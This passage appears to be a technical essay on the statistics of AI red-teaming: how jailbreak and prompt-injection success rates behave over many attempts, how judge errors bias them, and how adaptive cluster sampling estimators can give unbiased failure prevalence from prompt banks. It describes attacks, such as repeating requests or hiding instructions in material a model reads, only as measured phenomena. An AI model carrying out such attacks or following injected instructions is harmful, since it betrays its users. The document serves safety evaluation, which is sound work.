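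Simply repeating a request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. The best method in the earlier study reached 88%, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but if a method doesn't clearly beat simple repetition, its results don't show that its search adds anything.

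### Success within a budget

A success rate from many attempts can still be useful, because it measures how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. If attackers can try 100 times, a developer needs to know the rate for 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks on the same model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

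If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The measured rate for 100 attempts is much lower, which suggests that some targets are far harder than others and that repeated attempts on them mostly fail.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this kind of variation to predict the rate for large budgets. They assume that the chance of success varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $R_n$ is the share of requests on which at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds, then for large $n$ and $N$

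$$1 - R_N \approx (1 - R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is smaller when more requests have almost no chance of success. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate for 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

The ranking of two attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one method did worse than another against GPT-4.1-mini with a single attempt but better with 15. They warn that the fitted values are specific to a particular attacker, model, judge and set of requests. Their formula also treats the attempts on each request as independent, but in an adaptive search, later attempts depend on the results of earlier ones, so the safest way to measure the success rate for 1,000 attempts is to run all 1,000.

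A tester can do this by treating each complete search as one observation. The tester draws goals at random, starts each search from scratch, and records whether it succeeds within the budget. The searches are then independent, even though the attempts within each one are not. If 40 of 100 searches succeed, the estimate is 40% with a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. If each search made 50 attempts, using 5,000 as the sample size instead of 100 would give a standard error of 0.7 points, which is far too small. If the program carries what worked on one goal over to the next, the searches are no longer independent, and the tester needs to repeat the entire campaign to see how much its result varies.

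Choosing the best of several attacks creates another bias. Suppose ten attack templates each have a true success rate of 20%, and the tester tries each on a separate sample of 100 requests. By chance alone, the highest-scoring template will score about 26% on average. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish an attack's success rate on the requests used to build or choose it from its rate on new requests.

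### When the judge is wrong

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) warn that a judge's mistakes inflate the measured success rate of attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, an attacker who makes 50 attempts per goal will appear to succeed on about 40% of goals even if the system never fails.

A judge's false positives inflate the measured failure rate, and an adaptive search makes this worse. Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of inputs and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About ten in eleven of the failures flagged in a random sample will be false. These false failures can also cluster, and a program that searches near them will then find more. AI4I tried to limit such errors by counting a success only if a majority of three judge models confirmed it.

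Judges can also distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected success rate as

$$E[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a),$$

where $a$ is the true success probability, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the expected rates are 46% and 60%. When Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million responses, their success rates differed by up to 24% for particular models and 25% for particular attacks.

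Even a perfect judge cannot correct for badly chosen requests. The 160 "harmful" requests from Chu and colleagues included ten about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked these ten against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate and found that complying would clearly break the policy for only one.

### Comparing two systems

Developers often use success rates to claim that one system is safer than another. Suppose system A fails on 1% of inputs, and its failures are clustered, so half of the inputs near a failure also fail. System B fails on 3% of inputs, but its failures are scattered, so only 5% of the inputs near a failure also fail. If the loop draws 20% of its inputs fresh and the rest from near past failures, the measured failure rate is about 40% for A and 4.6% for B. System A looks almost nine times worse, although users would see three times as many failures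 from B.

The search loop gives each system a different set of tests, so the difference in rates reflects both how often each system fails and how well the search works on it. The comparison could still show which system is easier for this attacker to exploit, if the goals, budget and judging standards match. Even then, an attacker whose methods were developed against system A may do badly against system B only because nobody has adapted those methods to B.

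Published figures often come from different kinds of tests. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that, without added safeguards, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment and 31.5% in a web browser, whereas OpenAI reports how well its models resist known attacks. A model might resist every known attack and still fail against an attacker who adapts to it, so these figures can't be used to rank the two companies' models.

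Testing two systems on failures found in only one of them biases the comparison against that system. Suppose A and B each fail on 10% of a prompt bank, and B also fails on half of the prompts that A fails on. On a test made only of A's failures, A fails every time and B fails half the time, even though they fail equally often on the full bank.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found this effect in 18 older language models. They used each model in turn to remove the easy questions from four datasets, then tested all 18 on what remained. The ranking depended on which model was used as the filter. Except for the weakest, which had no room to fall, models typically dropped several places when the filter used the same underlying model, and none rose. In the two datasets where Phang and colleagues could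 check, the remaining questions also tended to be ones whose answers human annotators had disagreed about.

To compare prevalence, the tester can run both systems on the same random sample from the population, chosen without regard to either system's failures. If systems A and B have prevalences of 1% and 3% and their failures are independent, a sample of 200 inputs would estimate the difference of two percentage points with a standard error of 1.4 points. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 1,560 inputs.

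## How adaptive cluster sampling works and how its estimators stay unbiased

Adaptive cluster sampling bases its estimates on both fresh draws and the tests run near failures. In Thompson's design, the surveyor takes a random sample, searches around any unit that meets a condition, and then calculates the probabilities used to weight the results.

### From the initial sample to the final one

Before testing, the tester fixes a symmetric neighbourhood for each of the $N$ units in the population and a condition for expanding the search, such as "the system fails on this prompt". The outcome $y_i$ for unit $i$ can be a pass (0) or a failure (1), but it can also be a graded score. For example, it could be a harm score from 0 to 10, with the search expanding around any prompt that scores 5 or more. The aim is to estimate the population mean $\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i$, which is the prevalence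 of failures if every outcome is 0 or 1.

The procedure is then:

1. Draw a simple random sample of $n_1$ units, the *initial sample*, and test them.
2. Whenever a unit meets the condition, test all its neighbours.
3. Whenever one of those neighbours meets the condition, test its neighbours too, and carry on until every unit that meets the condition has had all its neighbours tested.

Thompson illustrates this with a map of 400 squares on which objects, such as animals, lie in a few patches. Squares that share a side are neighbours, and the design adds the neighbours of any sampled square that holds at least one object. An initial sample of 10 squares grows to 45. The map gives the number of objects in every square, so the 45 can be identified. Two of the initial squares fell on patches, one of 6 occupied squares and one of 11. The sample grew to include both patches and the 20 empty squares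 bordering them. The other 8 initial squares were empty, so the sample did not expand from them.

Each patch is a *network*, a group of units that all meet the condition and where finding any one leads to testing all the others. The 20 empty squares around the patches are *edge units*. A surveyor who finds a patch also tests its edge units, but starting from an edge unit does not lead to the patch, because the surveyor never expands the search around an empty square. Thompson counts any unit that fails the condition as a network of size one, so every unit belongs to exactly one network.

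This division depends on symmetric neighbourhoods. Without them, a tester who drew prompt B might never learn that drawing prompt A could also have led to it.

Edge units take as much work to test as any others, but published sample sizes can leave them out. Brown, Salehi and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive and unequal probability survey designs for environmental management*, describe a survey of ducks in which 10 initial plots grew to a final sample of 16. The 16 excludes the edge plots, which the observers also had to check to find where the network ended.

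### Why the usual weights fail

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides each outcome by the unit's inclusion probability. Let $m_i$ be the number of units in the network that contains unit $i$, and let $a_i$ be the total number of units in any networks that $i$ borders as an edge unit. Unit $i$ enters the final sample if the initial sample includes any of these $m_i + a_i$ units, so its inclusion probability is

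$$1 - \binom{N-m_i-a_i}{n_1}\bigg/\binom{N}{n_1}.$$

$\binom{N}{n_1}$ is the number of ways to choose $n_1$ units from $N$, and the ratio is the chance that the initial sample misses all the units that lead to $i$.

For a unit that meets the condition, $a_i$ is zero, and the surveyor knows $m_i$ after exploring the whole network. For an edge unit, the surveyor may not know $a_i$. Thompson's smallest example has five units in a row, with values 1, 0, 2, 10 and 1000. Adjacent units are neighbours, the search expands around values of 5 or more, and the initial sample has two units. The units with values 10 and 1000 form a network, and the unit with value 2 is its edge unit.

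If the initial sample is 0 and 2, the surveyor stops because neither value reaches 5. The unit with value 2 had a 90% chance of entering the final sample, because only one of the ten possible initial pairs, 1 and 0, would have missed it. If the fourth unit had been 3 instead of 10, the chance would have been 40%. The surveyor would have seen the same data in both cases, and so cannot tell which probability to use.

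Thompson solves this by using an edge unit in the estimate only if it was in the initial sample. The chance that it was is $n_1/N$, or 40% in the example. The estimate leaves out 2 when the surveyor reaches it only through 10 or 1000.

The opposite rule also works sometimes. Zhang and Oğuz-Alper (2020), in *Bipartite incidence graph sampling*, show that the surveyor could count edge unit 2 only when the search reaches it through its network, which happens with probability 70%. In the five-unit example, the resulting estimator is unbiased and its variance is less than 1% higher. The rule fails if an edge unit borders two networks, because the surveyor may find one and not learn about the other.

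With pass-or-fail outcomes, edge units are passing inputs, so they add zero to the estimated total whatever their weight. Zhang (2020), in *Sampling designs for epidemic prevalence estimation*, makes this point about contact tracing, where the edge units are uninfected people who have met an infected person. Their inclusion probabilities are unknown, but the estimate does not need them. Thompson's rule matters when edge units have nonzero values, such as harm scores of 1 or 2 on prompts below the threshold of 5.

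### Averaging within networks

Thompson's modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimator replaces the value of each initial unit by the average value in its network. If unit $k$ of the initial sample belongs to a network $A_k$ of $m_k$ units, then

$$\hat\mu_{HH} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{k=1}^{n_1} w_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{m_k}\sum_{j \in A_k} y_j.$$

A network enters the average as many times as the initial sample hits it.

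To see that this is unbiased, let $z_i$ be the number of initial units that fall in the same network as unit $i$. Each of them brings $y_i/m_i$ into the sum. A simple random sample of $n_1$ units from $N$ contains on average $n_1 m_i/N$ units from a group of $m_i$, so

$$E[\hat\mu_{HH}] = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E[z_i]\,\frac{y_i}{m_i} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{n_1 m_i}{N}\cdot\frac{y_i}{m_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = \mu.$$

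The network sizes cancel. The proof makes no assumption about how many networks there are, how large they are or where they lie.

There is a shorter way to see the same thing, which *Better understanding of the multivariate hypergeometric distribution with implications in design-based survey sampling* (2021) describes as sampling from a "locally flattened" population. Replace every value by the average of its network, and the five units become 1, 0, 2, 505 and 505. Their mean is still 202.6, because averaging within a network leaves its total unchanged. The estimator is just the mean of a simple random sample from the flattened population, so its variance follows from the standard formula:

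$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_{HH}) = \frac{N-n_1}{N n_1}\cdot\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i-\mu)^2.$$

A surveyor who has only the sample can estimate this without bias by

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat\mu_{HH}) = \frac{N-n_1}{N n_1}\cdot\frac{1}{n_1-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n_1}(w_k-\hat\mu_{HH})^2.$$

These formulas are for an initial sample drawn without replacement. The variance is then $1-(n_1-1)/(N-1)$ times what it would be with replacement. This factor is 0.75 for two units out of five but 0.98 for 200 prompts out of 10,000.

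Equal averaging is one of many ways to keep the estimate unbiased. In *Incidence weighting estimation under bipartite incidence graph sampling*, Patone and Zhang (2020) prove that any fixed division of a unit's value among the units that lead to it gives an unbiased estimate, provided that the shares add up to one. They trace the idea to surveys of hospital patients in the 1960s. A patient who had attended three hospitals could enter the sample through any of them, so the surveyors credited a third of the patient to each. In the five-unit example, a surveyor could credit the whole network total of 1010 to the unit 10 and nothing to the unit 1000. The estimate would still average 202.6, but its variance would rise from 22,862 to 61,115, because the network total would enter the estimate only when the unit 10 was drawn.

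### Weighting whole networks

The modified Horvitz-Thompson estimator uses each network once, however many initial units hit it, and divides the network's total by the chance of finding it. For a network $j$ with $m_j$ units and total $Y_j$,

$$\hat\mu_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\frac{Y_j}{\pi_j}, \qquad \pi_j = 1 - \binom{N-m_j}{n_1}\bigg/\binom{N}{n_1},$$

where the sum runs over the distinct networks that the initial sample hits. If the surveyor draws the initial sample with replacement, $\pi_j$ is $1-(1-m_j/N)^{n_1}$ instead.

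Here the proof takes one line. Let $v_j$ be 1 if the initial sample hits network $j$ and 0 if it does not, so that $E[v_j] = \pi_j$. Summing over all the networks in the population gives

$$E[\hat\mu_{HT}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j E[v_j]\,\frac{Y_j}{\pi_j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j Y_j = \mu,$$

where the last step holds because every unit belongs to exactly one network.

Take a bank of 10,000 prompts and an initial sample of 200, of which two fail. One of the two leads to a network of 30 failing prompts, and the other has no failing neighbours. The initial sample had a 45.5% chance of hitting the network of 30 and a 2% chance of including the isolated failure. The estimated number of failures in the bank is

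$$\frac{30}{0.455} + \frac{1}{0.02} \approx 66 + 50 = 116,$$

a prevalence of about 1.2%. If the search also tested 40 edge units, the tester ran 269 prompts in all and 31 of them failed, so the raw failure rate is 11.5%. The weighted estimate gives the isolated failure almost as much influence as the other 30 together, because the tester was so much less likely to find it.

The variance depends on how likely the initial sample is to hit two networks at once. For different networks $j$ and $h$ this probability is

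$$\pi_{jh} = 1 - \left[\binom{N-m_j}{n_1} + \binom{N-m_h}{n_1} - \binom{N-m_j-m_h}{n_1}\right]\bigg/\binom{N}{n_1},$$

and, with $\pi_{jj}$ defined as $\pi_j$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_{HT}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_j\sum_h Y_j Y_h\,\frac{\pi_{jh}-\pi_j\pi_h}{\pi_j\pi_h}.$$

To estimate this variance from a sample, the surveyor sums over only the networks in the estimate and divides each term by $\pi_{jh}$. In the five-unit example the true variance is 17,418, and it depends almost entirely on whether the initial sample includes a unit from the network of 10 and 1000. That network's term alone is $1010^2 \times (0.3/0.7)/25 \approx 17{,}487$, and the remaining terms slightly reduce the total.

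All these calculations need the full size of every network the search finds, so a tester cannot simply stop when the money runs out. Some surveyors have limited the search to a set number of steps from the initial sample. *Adaptive rectangular sampling* reports that the statisticians who introduced this limit used a biased estimator with it. Zhang points out that a surveyor can cap the number of rounds without bias, but only by discarding any case if some possible route into the sample is unknown.

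### What unbiasedness means for one sample

Thompson's map shows how far a single unbiased estimate can be from the truth. The true mean is 0.475 objects per square. The 45 squares in the final sample hold 143 objects, an average of 3.18. The two patches hold 36 objects in 6 squares and 107 in 11, so the modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimate is

$$\frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{36}{6}+\frac{107}{11}\right) \approx 1.57.$$

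The probabilities of hitting the patches are 14.2% and 24.6%, so the modified Horvitz-Thompson estimate is

$$\frac{1}{400}\left(\frac{36}{0.142}+\frac{107}{0.246}\right) \approx 1.72.$$

Both estimates are much better than 3.18, but still more than three times too high. The initial sample in the illustration was unusual. Ten random squares have only about a 3% chance of hitting both of these patches, and about 58% of such samples miss every occupied square on the map and give an estimate of zero. The estimators are right on average because the many zeros balance the few large overestimates.

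The estimated variance can mislead in the same way. In the five-unit example, an initial sample of 10 and 1000 gives a modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimate of 505. Both flattened values are 505, so the estimated variance is zero, although the estimate is two and a half times the true mean. The three initial samples that miss the network give estimates between 0.5 and 1.5, with estimated variances of at most 0.6. The estimated variances average 22,862 over all ten possible samples, which equals the true variance, but in these four samples the surveyor would wrongly conclude that the estimate was almost exact.

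### Ignoring the luck of the draw

Both modified estimators depend on which of the tested units came from the initial sample. In the five-unit example, three different initial samples (2 and 10, 2 and 1000, 10 and 1000) all lead the surveyor to test 2, 10 and 1000. The modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimates are 253.5, 253.5 and 505. The surveyor has learned the same thing about the population each time, so the estimates differ only because of which units were drawn first by chance.

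The *Rao-Blackwell method* removes this luck by averaging. The surveyor lists every initial sample that would have led to the same final data, calculates the estimate for each, and takes the mean, here 337.33. Statisticians call the data stripped of their history, meaning the set of tested units with their values, the *minimal sufficient statistic*. It is the most compact summary that loses no information about the population. If $D$ stands for this summary and $t$ for any unbiased estimator, the improved estimator is $E[t \mid D]$. Averaging within groups of samples does not change the overall average, so the new estimator is also unbiased, and

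$$\mathrm{Var}\big(E[t \mid D]\big) = \mathrm{Var}(t) - E\big[\mathrm{Var}(t \mid D)\big].$$

The variance falls by the average variation within the groups. For the modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, it falls from 22,862 to 18,645. The modified Horvitz-Thompson estimates for the same three initial samples are 289.57, 289.57 and 288.57, which differ only because the unit with value 2 is left out of the last one. Averaging them to 289.24 reduces the variance from 17,418.4 to 17,418.3.

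The method gives the same improved estimator whether it starts from the plain mean of the initial sample or from the modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, but a different one if it starts from the modified Horvitz-Thompson estimator. In many textbook problems, by contrast, every unbiased starting estimator leads to the same improved estimator, which is then the best possible.

The textbook result requires the sufficient statistic to be *complete*, meaning that the only function of it that averages zero for every possible population is one that is always zero. The statistic in adaptive cluster sampling is not complete, because the two improved estimators both average $\mu$ for every population but can give different estimates from the same sample. Their difference therefore always averages zero without always being zero. In the five-unit example, the improved Hansen-Hurwitz estimate is 36.07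 below the improved Horvitz-Thompson estimate in four of the ten initial samples, 48.10 above it in three, and equal to it in three. Thompson attributes the lack of completeness to the labels in the data, which identify the units the surveyor tested and are recorded along with the values found.

The choice between the estimators therefore depends on the population. García-Segador and Zhang (2024), in *On Admissibility in Bipartite Incidence Graph Sampling*, study which ones are *admissible*, meaning that no other estimator has a variance at least as low for every population and lower for some. They consider only unbiased estimators that do not change when units with a value of zero are removed from the population. Within that class, the improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator is admissible, but the unimproved version is not. However, a slightly modified Rao-Blackwell method turns any other estimator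 in the class into an admissible one too, so admissibility does not identify a single best estimator.

The method can be laborious, because a large final sample could have come from a huge number of initial samples. In *Improved unbiased estimators in adaptive cluster sampling*, Dryver and Thompson (2005) average over less compact summaries of the data, which gives up some of the possible improvement but produces estimators as easy to compute as the originals. Thompson also warns that the unbiased variance estimates for the fully improved estimators can be negative.

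With pass-or-fail outcomes, a tester who uses the modified Horvitz-Thompson estimator can skip this averaging step. Every edge unit has a value of zero, so the estimate is the same whether or not the unit was in the initial sample.

### All the estimators on five units

Suppose the surveyor's initial sample is the units with values 1 and 10. The value 10 meets the condition, so the surveyor tests its neighbours, 2 and 1000. The value 1000 also meets the condition, but its only neighbour is 10, which is already in the sample. The final sample is 1, 2, 10 and 1000.

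The unit 1 is a network of size one, and 10 belongs to a network with an average of 505, so the modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimate is $(1+505)/2 = 253$. The initial sample had a 40% chance of including the unit 1. It would miss the network of two only by drawing both units from the other three, so the chance of hitting that network was $1-\binom{3}{2}/\binom{5}{2} = 1 - 3/10 = 0.7$. The modified Horvitz-Thompson estimate is

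$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{1}{0.4}+\frac{1010}{0.7}\right) \approx 289.07.$$

Thompson also tries two ordinary estimators that ignore how the sample grew. One is the mean of all the units in the final sample. The other is the mean of the cluster means, where a cluster is a network plus its edge units. The cluster of 2, 10 and 1000 averages 337.33, so this estimate is $(1+337.33)/2 = 169.17$.

The table gives the estimates for this initial sample, followed by the results over all ten possible initial samples. The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance of the estimates from the true mean of 202.6. It equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

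| Estimator | Estimate from 1 and 10 | Bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the initial sample | 5.50 | 0 | 59,615 |
| Modified Hansen-Hurwitz | 253.00 | 0 | 22,862 |
| Modified Hansen-Hurwitz, improved | 253.00 | 0 | 18,645 |
| Modified Horvitz-Thompson | 289.07 | 0 | 17,418.4 |
| Modified Horvitz-Thompson, improved | 289.07 | 0 | 17,418.3 |
| Plain mean of the final sample | 253.25 | 0.15 | 18,660 |
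| Mean of the cluster means | 169.17 | −33.53 | 18,093 |

(Thompson prints a bias of −33.43 and an error of 18,086 for the cluster means, because the preprint gives the average of 1 and 337.33 as 169.67.)

The mean of the initial sample is unbiased but does worst, because it depends so heavily on drawing the unit with value 1000 directly. The mean of the cluster means has a large bias, yet its mean squared error is lower than that of either version of the modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimator. A biased estimator can do well on a particular population, but the surveyor cannot tell from the sample whether this is one of those populations.

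The near-perfect result for the plain mean of the final sample looks like an argument for not bothering with the weights at all. It is a coincidence of the numbers. The mean is unbiased if each unit has an average weight of 1/5 over the ten initial samples. Seven of them lead the surveyor to the unit 1000. In four of these the final sample has four units, so 1000 has a weight of 1/4, and in the other three it has three units, so the weight is 1/3. The average over all ten is

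$$\frac{4 \times \tfrac14 + 3 \times \tfrac13}{10} = \frac15.$$

The unit with value 10 is in the same final samples, so its average weight is also exactly 1/5. The other units' weights are wrong (0.3 for the unit with value 2, and 0.15 each for the units with values 1 and 0), but their values are so small that the total bias is only 0.15.

The coincidence disappears when the size of the initial sample changes. With one initial unit, the plain mean of the final sample is too low by 67 on average, and with three it is too high by 24. The bias is much worse in a large population with rare failures. If a bank of 10,000 prompts contains a single network of 100 failures with 20 edge units, and the initial sample has 200 prompts, the share of failures in the final sample averages about 27%, compared with a true prevalence of 1%.

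## What adaptive cluster sampling gains and loses when the outcome is pass or fail

Thompson's estimators and the failure rate in a simple random sample are both right on average, though the failure rate is much easier to calculate. The choice between them therefore depends on which has the lower variance for the same amount of work. Since the tester has to run every neighbour of every failure, the fair comparison is with a simple random sample as large as the adaptive design's *final* sample. The adaptive design's variance can be many times lower or nearly twice as high, depending heavily on whether the tester records a graded score or only a pass or a failure.

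### When following up a find reduces the variance

The modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimator averages the values within each network, which reduces the variance only if those values differ. Let $w_i$ be the average in unit $i$'s network, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the values in the whole population, and let

$$\sigma_W^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-w_i)^2$$

be the part of it that lies within networks. If the final sample has $n$ units on average, Thompson's condition for beating a simple random sample of $n$ units can be written as

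$$\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma^2} > \frac{1/n_1 - 1/n}{1/n_1 - 1/N}.$$

When the population is much larger than the sample, the right-hand side is close to $1-n_1/n$, the share of the final sample that came from following up on finds. If half of the tests are follow-ups, more than half of the variance has to lie within networks.

Thompson tried the design on three populations of 400 squares. The first is the map from the previous section, with 190 objects on 21 squares in three patches. An initial sample of 10 squares grows to about 18, so follow-ups make up 45% of the final sample. About 48% of the population's variance lies within networks, which is only slightly more than that share, so the design does only slightly better than simple random sampling.

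Another population has almost the same number of objects, 189, but they are in only nine squares, two of which hold 82 and 86. Within-network variance is 72% of the total, and an initial sample of 10 squares grows to only about 12. An ordinary sample depends heavily on including one of the two crowded squares, but the adaptive design can also reach them when the initial sample includes any occupied square nearby.

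The remaining population has the same pattern as the first map, but the surveyor records only whether a square is occupied (1) or empty (0). The table gives design effects, so a value below 1 means the adaptive design has lower variance.

| Population | Estimator | 10 initial squares | 50 initial squares | 200 initial squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, looser patches | Hansen-Hurwitz | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
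| | Horvitz-Thompson | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.065 |
| Counts, tight patches | Hansen-Hurwitz | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| | Horvitz-Thompson | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.072 |
| Occupied or empty | Hansen-Hurwitz | 1.87 | 1.64 | 1.27 |
| | Horvitz-Thompson | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0.105 |

With tight patches, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is between 2.8 times (for one initial square) and 13.9 times (for 200) as efficient as random sampling. With occupied-or-empty data, the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is less efficient than random sampling at every sample size. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator does not match random sampling until there are 50 initial squares, when the surveyor visits an average of 76 squares, or 19% of the map.

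### Why pass-or-fail data are different

Every member of a failing network has the value 1, so averaging within networks leaves each value unchanged, and the modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimate equals the failure rate of the initial sample. Follow-up tests don't change this estimate, even if the tester runs hundreds of them.

The Horvitz-Thompson form does use the follow-ups, because it needs the size $m_j$ of each network to work out the chance $\pi_j$ of hitting it. But in a large bank the size cancels. If $n_1 m_j$ is small compared with $N$, then $\pi_j \approx n_1 m_j/N$, and the network adds

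$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{m_j}{\pi_j} \approx \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{m_j N}{n_1 m_j} = \frac{1}{n_1}$$

to the estimated prevalence, whether it contains 4 failures or 40. The estimate is then the number of distinct failing networks hit, divided by $n_1$. In a large bank, two initial tests rarely hit the same network, so this too is just the failure rate of the initial sample.

The two forms come apart when the initial sample is likely to hit a network more than once, because repeat hits change only the Hansen-Hurwitz estimate. If the tester expects $\lambda = n_1 m_j/N$ hits on a rare network, the network's contribution to the variance under Horvitz-Thompson is about

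$$\frac{\lambda}{e^{\lambda}-1}$$

times its contribution under Hansen-Hurwitz. The ratio is 0.96 when $\lambda$ is 0.08, 0.52 when it is 1.2, and 0.03 when it is 5. This explains the fall from 1.72 to 0.105 in Thompson's table. It also supports the advice in *Comparison between Hansen-Hurwitz and Horvitz-Thompson estimators for adaptive cluster sampling* (2003), which strongly recommends the Horvitz-Thompson form even though it is harder to compute.

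That form can still have a higher variance than ordinary sampling, even when the sample covers much of the population. Salehi and Smith (2021), in *Adaptive two-stage inverse sampling design to estimate density, abundance, and occupancy*, simulated a version of the design on a map of 300 squares that recorded only the presence or absence of a species. They compared it with ordinary sampling of the same size from the same 12 blocks. The adaptive design's variance was 19% to 30% higher with the Horvitz-Thompson form and 41% to 96% higher with Hansen-Hurwitz, even though the largest samples covered 134 squares. The species occupied two large patches, but many of the occupied squares touched only at their corners. Under the usual rule that neighbours share a side, the patches split into small networks, which give a small $\lambda$.

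### An example with 10,000 prompts

Suppose a chatbot fails on 100 of the 10,000 prompts in a bank, and the failures form networks of 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4 prompts. The tester draws 200 initial prompts with replacement. The chance of hitting a network of $m$ prompts is $1-(1-m/10{,}000)^{200}$.

| Failures in network | Chance of hitting it | Average failures found | Failures it adds to the estimate if hit |
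|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.70 | 42.0 | 86 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 6.6 | 61 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 55 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.7 | 53 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 52 |

The tester finds about 51 failures on average. If each network has twice as many edge units as failures, the tester also runs about 100 passing neighbours, which brings the total to roughly 350 tests. The raw failure rate is then close to 15%, compared with a true prevalence of 1%.

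Network size has little effect on the values in the last column. The four smaller networks each add nearly the same amount, close to the limit of $N/n_1 = 50$.

The variance formula in the previous section gives the Horvitz-Thompson estimate a standard error of 0.57 percentage points. The initial 200 tests alone would give 0.70 points, so the follow-ups help. Running 350 random tests would reduce the error further, to 0.53 points, but would find only 3.5 failures on average, about a fifteenth as many as the adaptive design.

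The random tests would, however, reach more of the *networks* (2.0 on average, compared with 1.4) and be less likely to find nothing (3%, compared with 13%). The adaptive design is better for a developer who wants many examples of one fault, but random tests may be better for learning how many different faults there are.

The result also depends on how large the initial sample is.

| Initial tests | Total tests, on average | Failures found, on average | Design effect, Hansen-Hurwitz | Design effect, Horvitz-Thompson |
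|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 196 | 32 | 1.96 | 1.59 |
| 200 | 352 | 51 | 1.76 | 1.16 |
| 400 | 608 | 71 | 1.52 | 0.68 |

With 400 initial tests, the tester expects to hit the network of 60 more than twice, and the adaptive design becomes the more precise of the two after running only 6% of the bank. If the same 100 failures were in a bank of 100,000 prompts, this advantage would disappear again. With 200 initial tests from that bank, the variance would be only 4% lower than without the follow-ups. For the rare failures that most concern developers, the follow-ups will usually find more failures but barely improve the precision of the estimate.

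### What the follow-up tests are good for

Graded outcomes can reverse the comparison. Suppose that 10 of the 100 failures have a harm score of 10, the other 90 have a score of 1, and the five networks contain 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0 of the severe failures. About 67% of the variance in scores then lies within networks, and follow-ups make up only 43% of the tests. The design effect for the average harm score is 0.58 with the Hansen-Hurwitz form and 0.39 with Horvitz-Thompson. A mild failure leads the tester to severe ones nearby, as a nearly empty square led Thompson's surveyor to crowded ones. This gain would disappear if all the failures within each network were equally harmful.

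The comparison also changes if follow-ups cost less than initial tests. Thompson suggests calculating the total cost as $C = c_1 n_1 + c_2 n_2$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of initial and follow-up tests, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of each. In the pass-or-fail example with 200 initial tests, the adaptive design is as precise as about 303 random tests. The 150 or so follow-ups therefore add as much precision as about 103 more random tests, and they are the cheaper way to get it if each costs less than about two thirds as much as an initial test. This could happen if the tester has to build a new software environment for each initial task but can run variants of the task in the same one. With the Hansen-Hurwitz form, the follow-ups add no precision.

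Follow-ups also reveal the size of each network hit, which the initial sample cannot show. The search finds large networks more easily, so the sizes it finds are biased toward large ones. In the example, the average network has 20 failures, but the average failure belongs to a network of 41.5. The inclusion probabilities correct for this. Just as $\sum m_j/\pi_j$ estimates the number of failures, $\sum 1/\pi_j$ over the failing networks hit is an unbiased estimate of the number of *distinct failing networks*. The true number in the example is 5, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 5.2. A tester who hits only the network of 60 will estimate 1.4 networks, and one who hits only the network of 4 will estimate 13.

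Surveyors sometimes accept a less precise estimate because each find is valuable in itself. In tuberculosis surveys, for example, most people found to have the disease can be cured. Kenya's 2015–16 survey examined 63,050 people and found 305 cases, at a cost of more than $16,300 per case. In *Sequential adaptive strategy for population-based sampling of a rare and clustered disease*, Mecatti, Sismanidis and Furfaro (2020) propose that survey teams follow a planned route and, whenever they find unusually many cases in one area, also survey the next.

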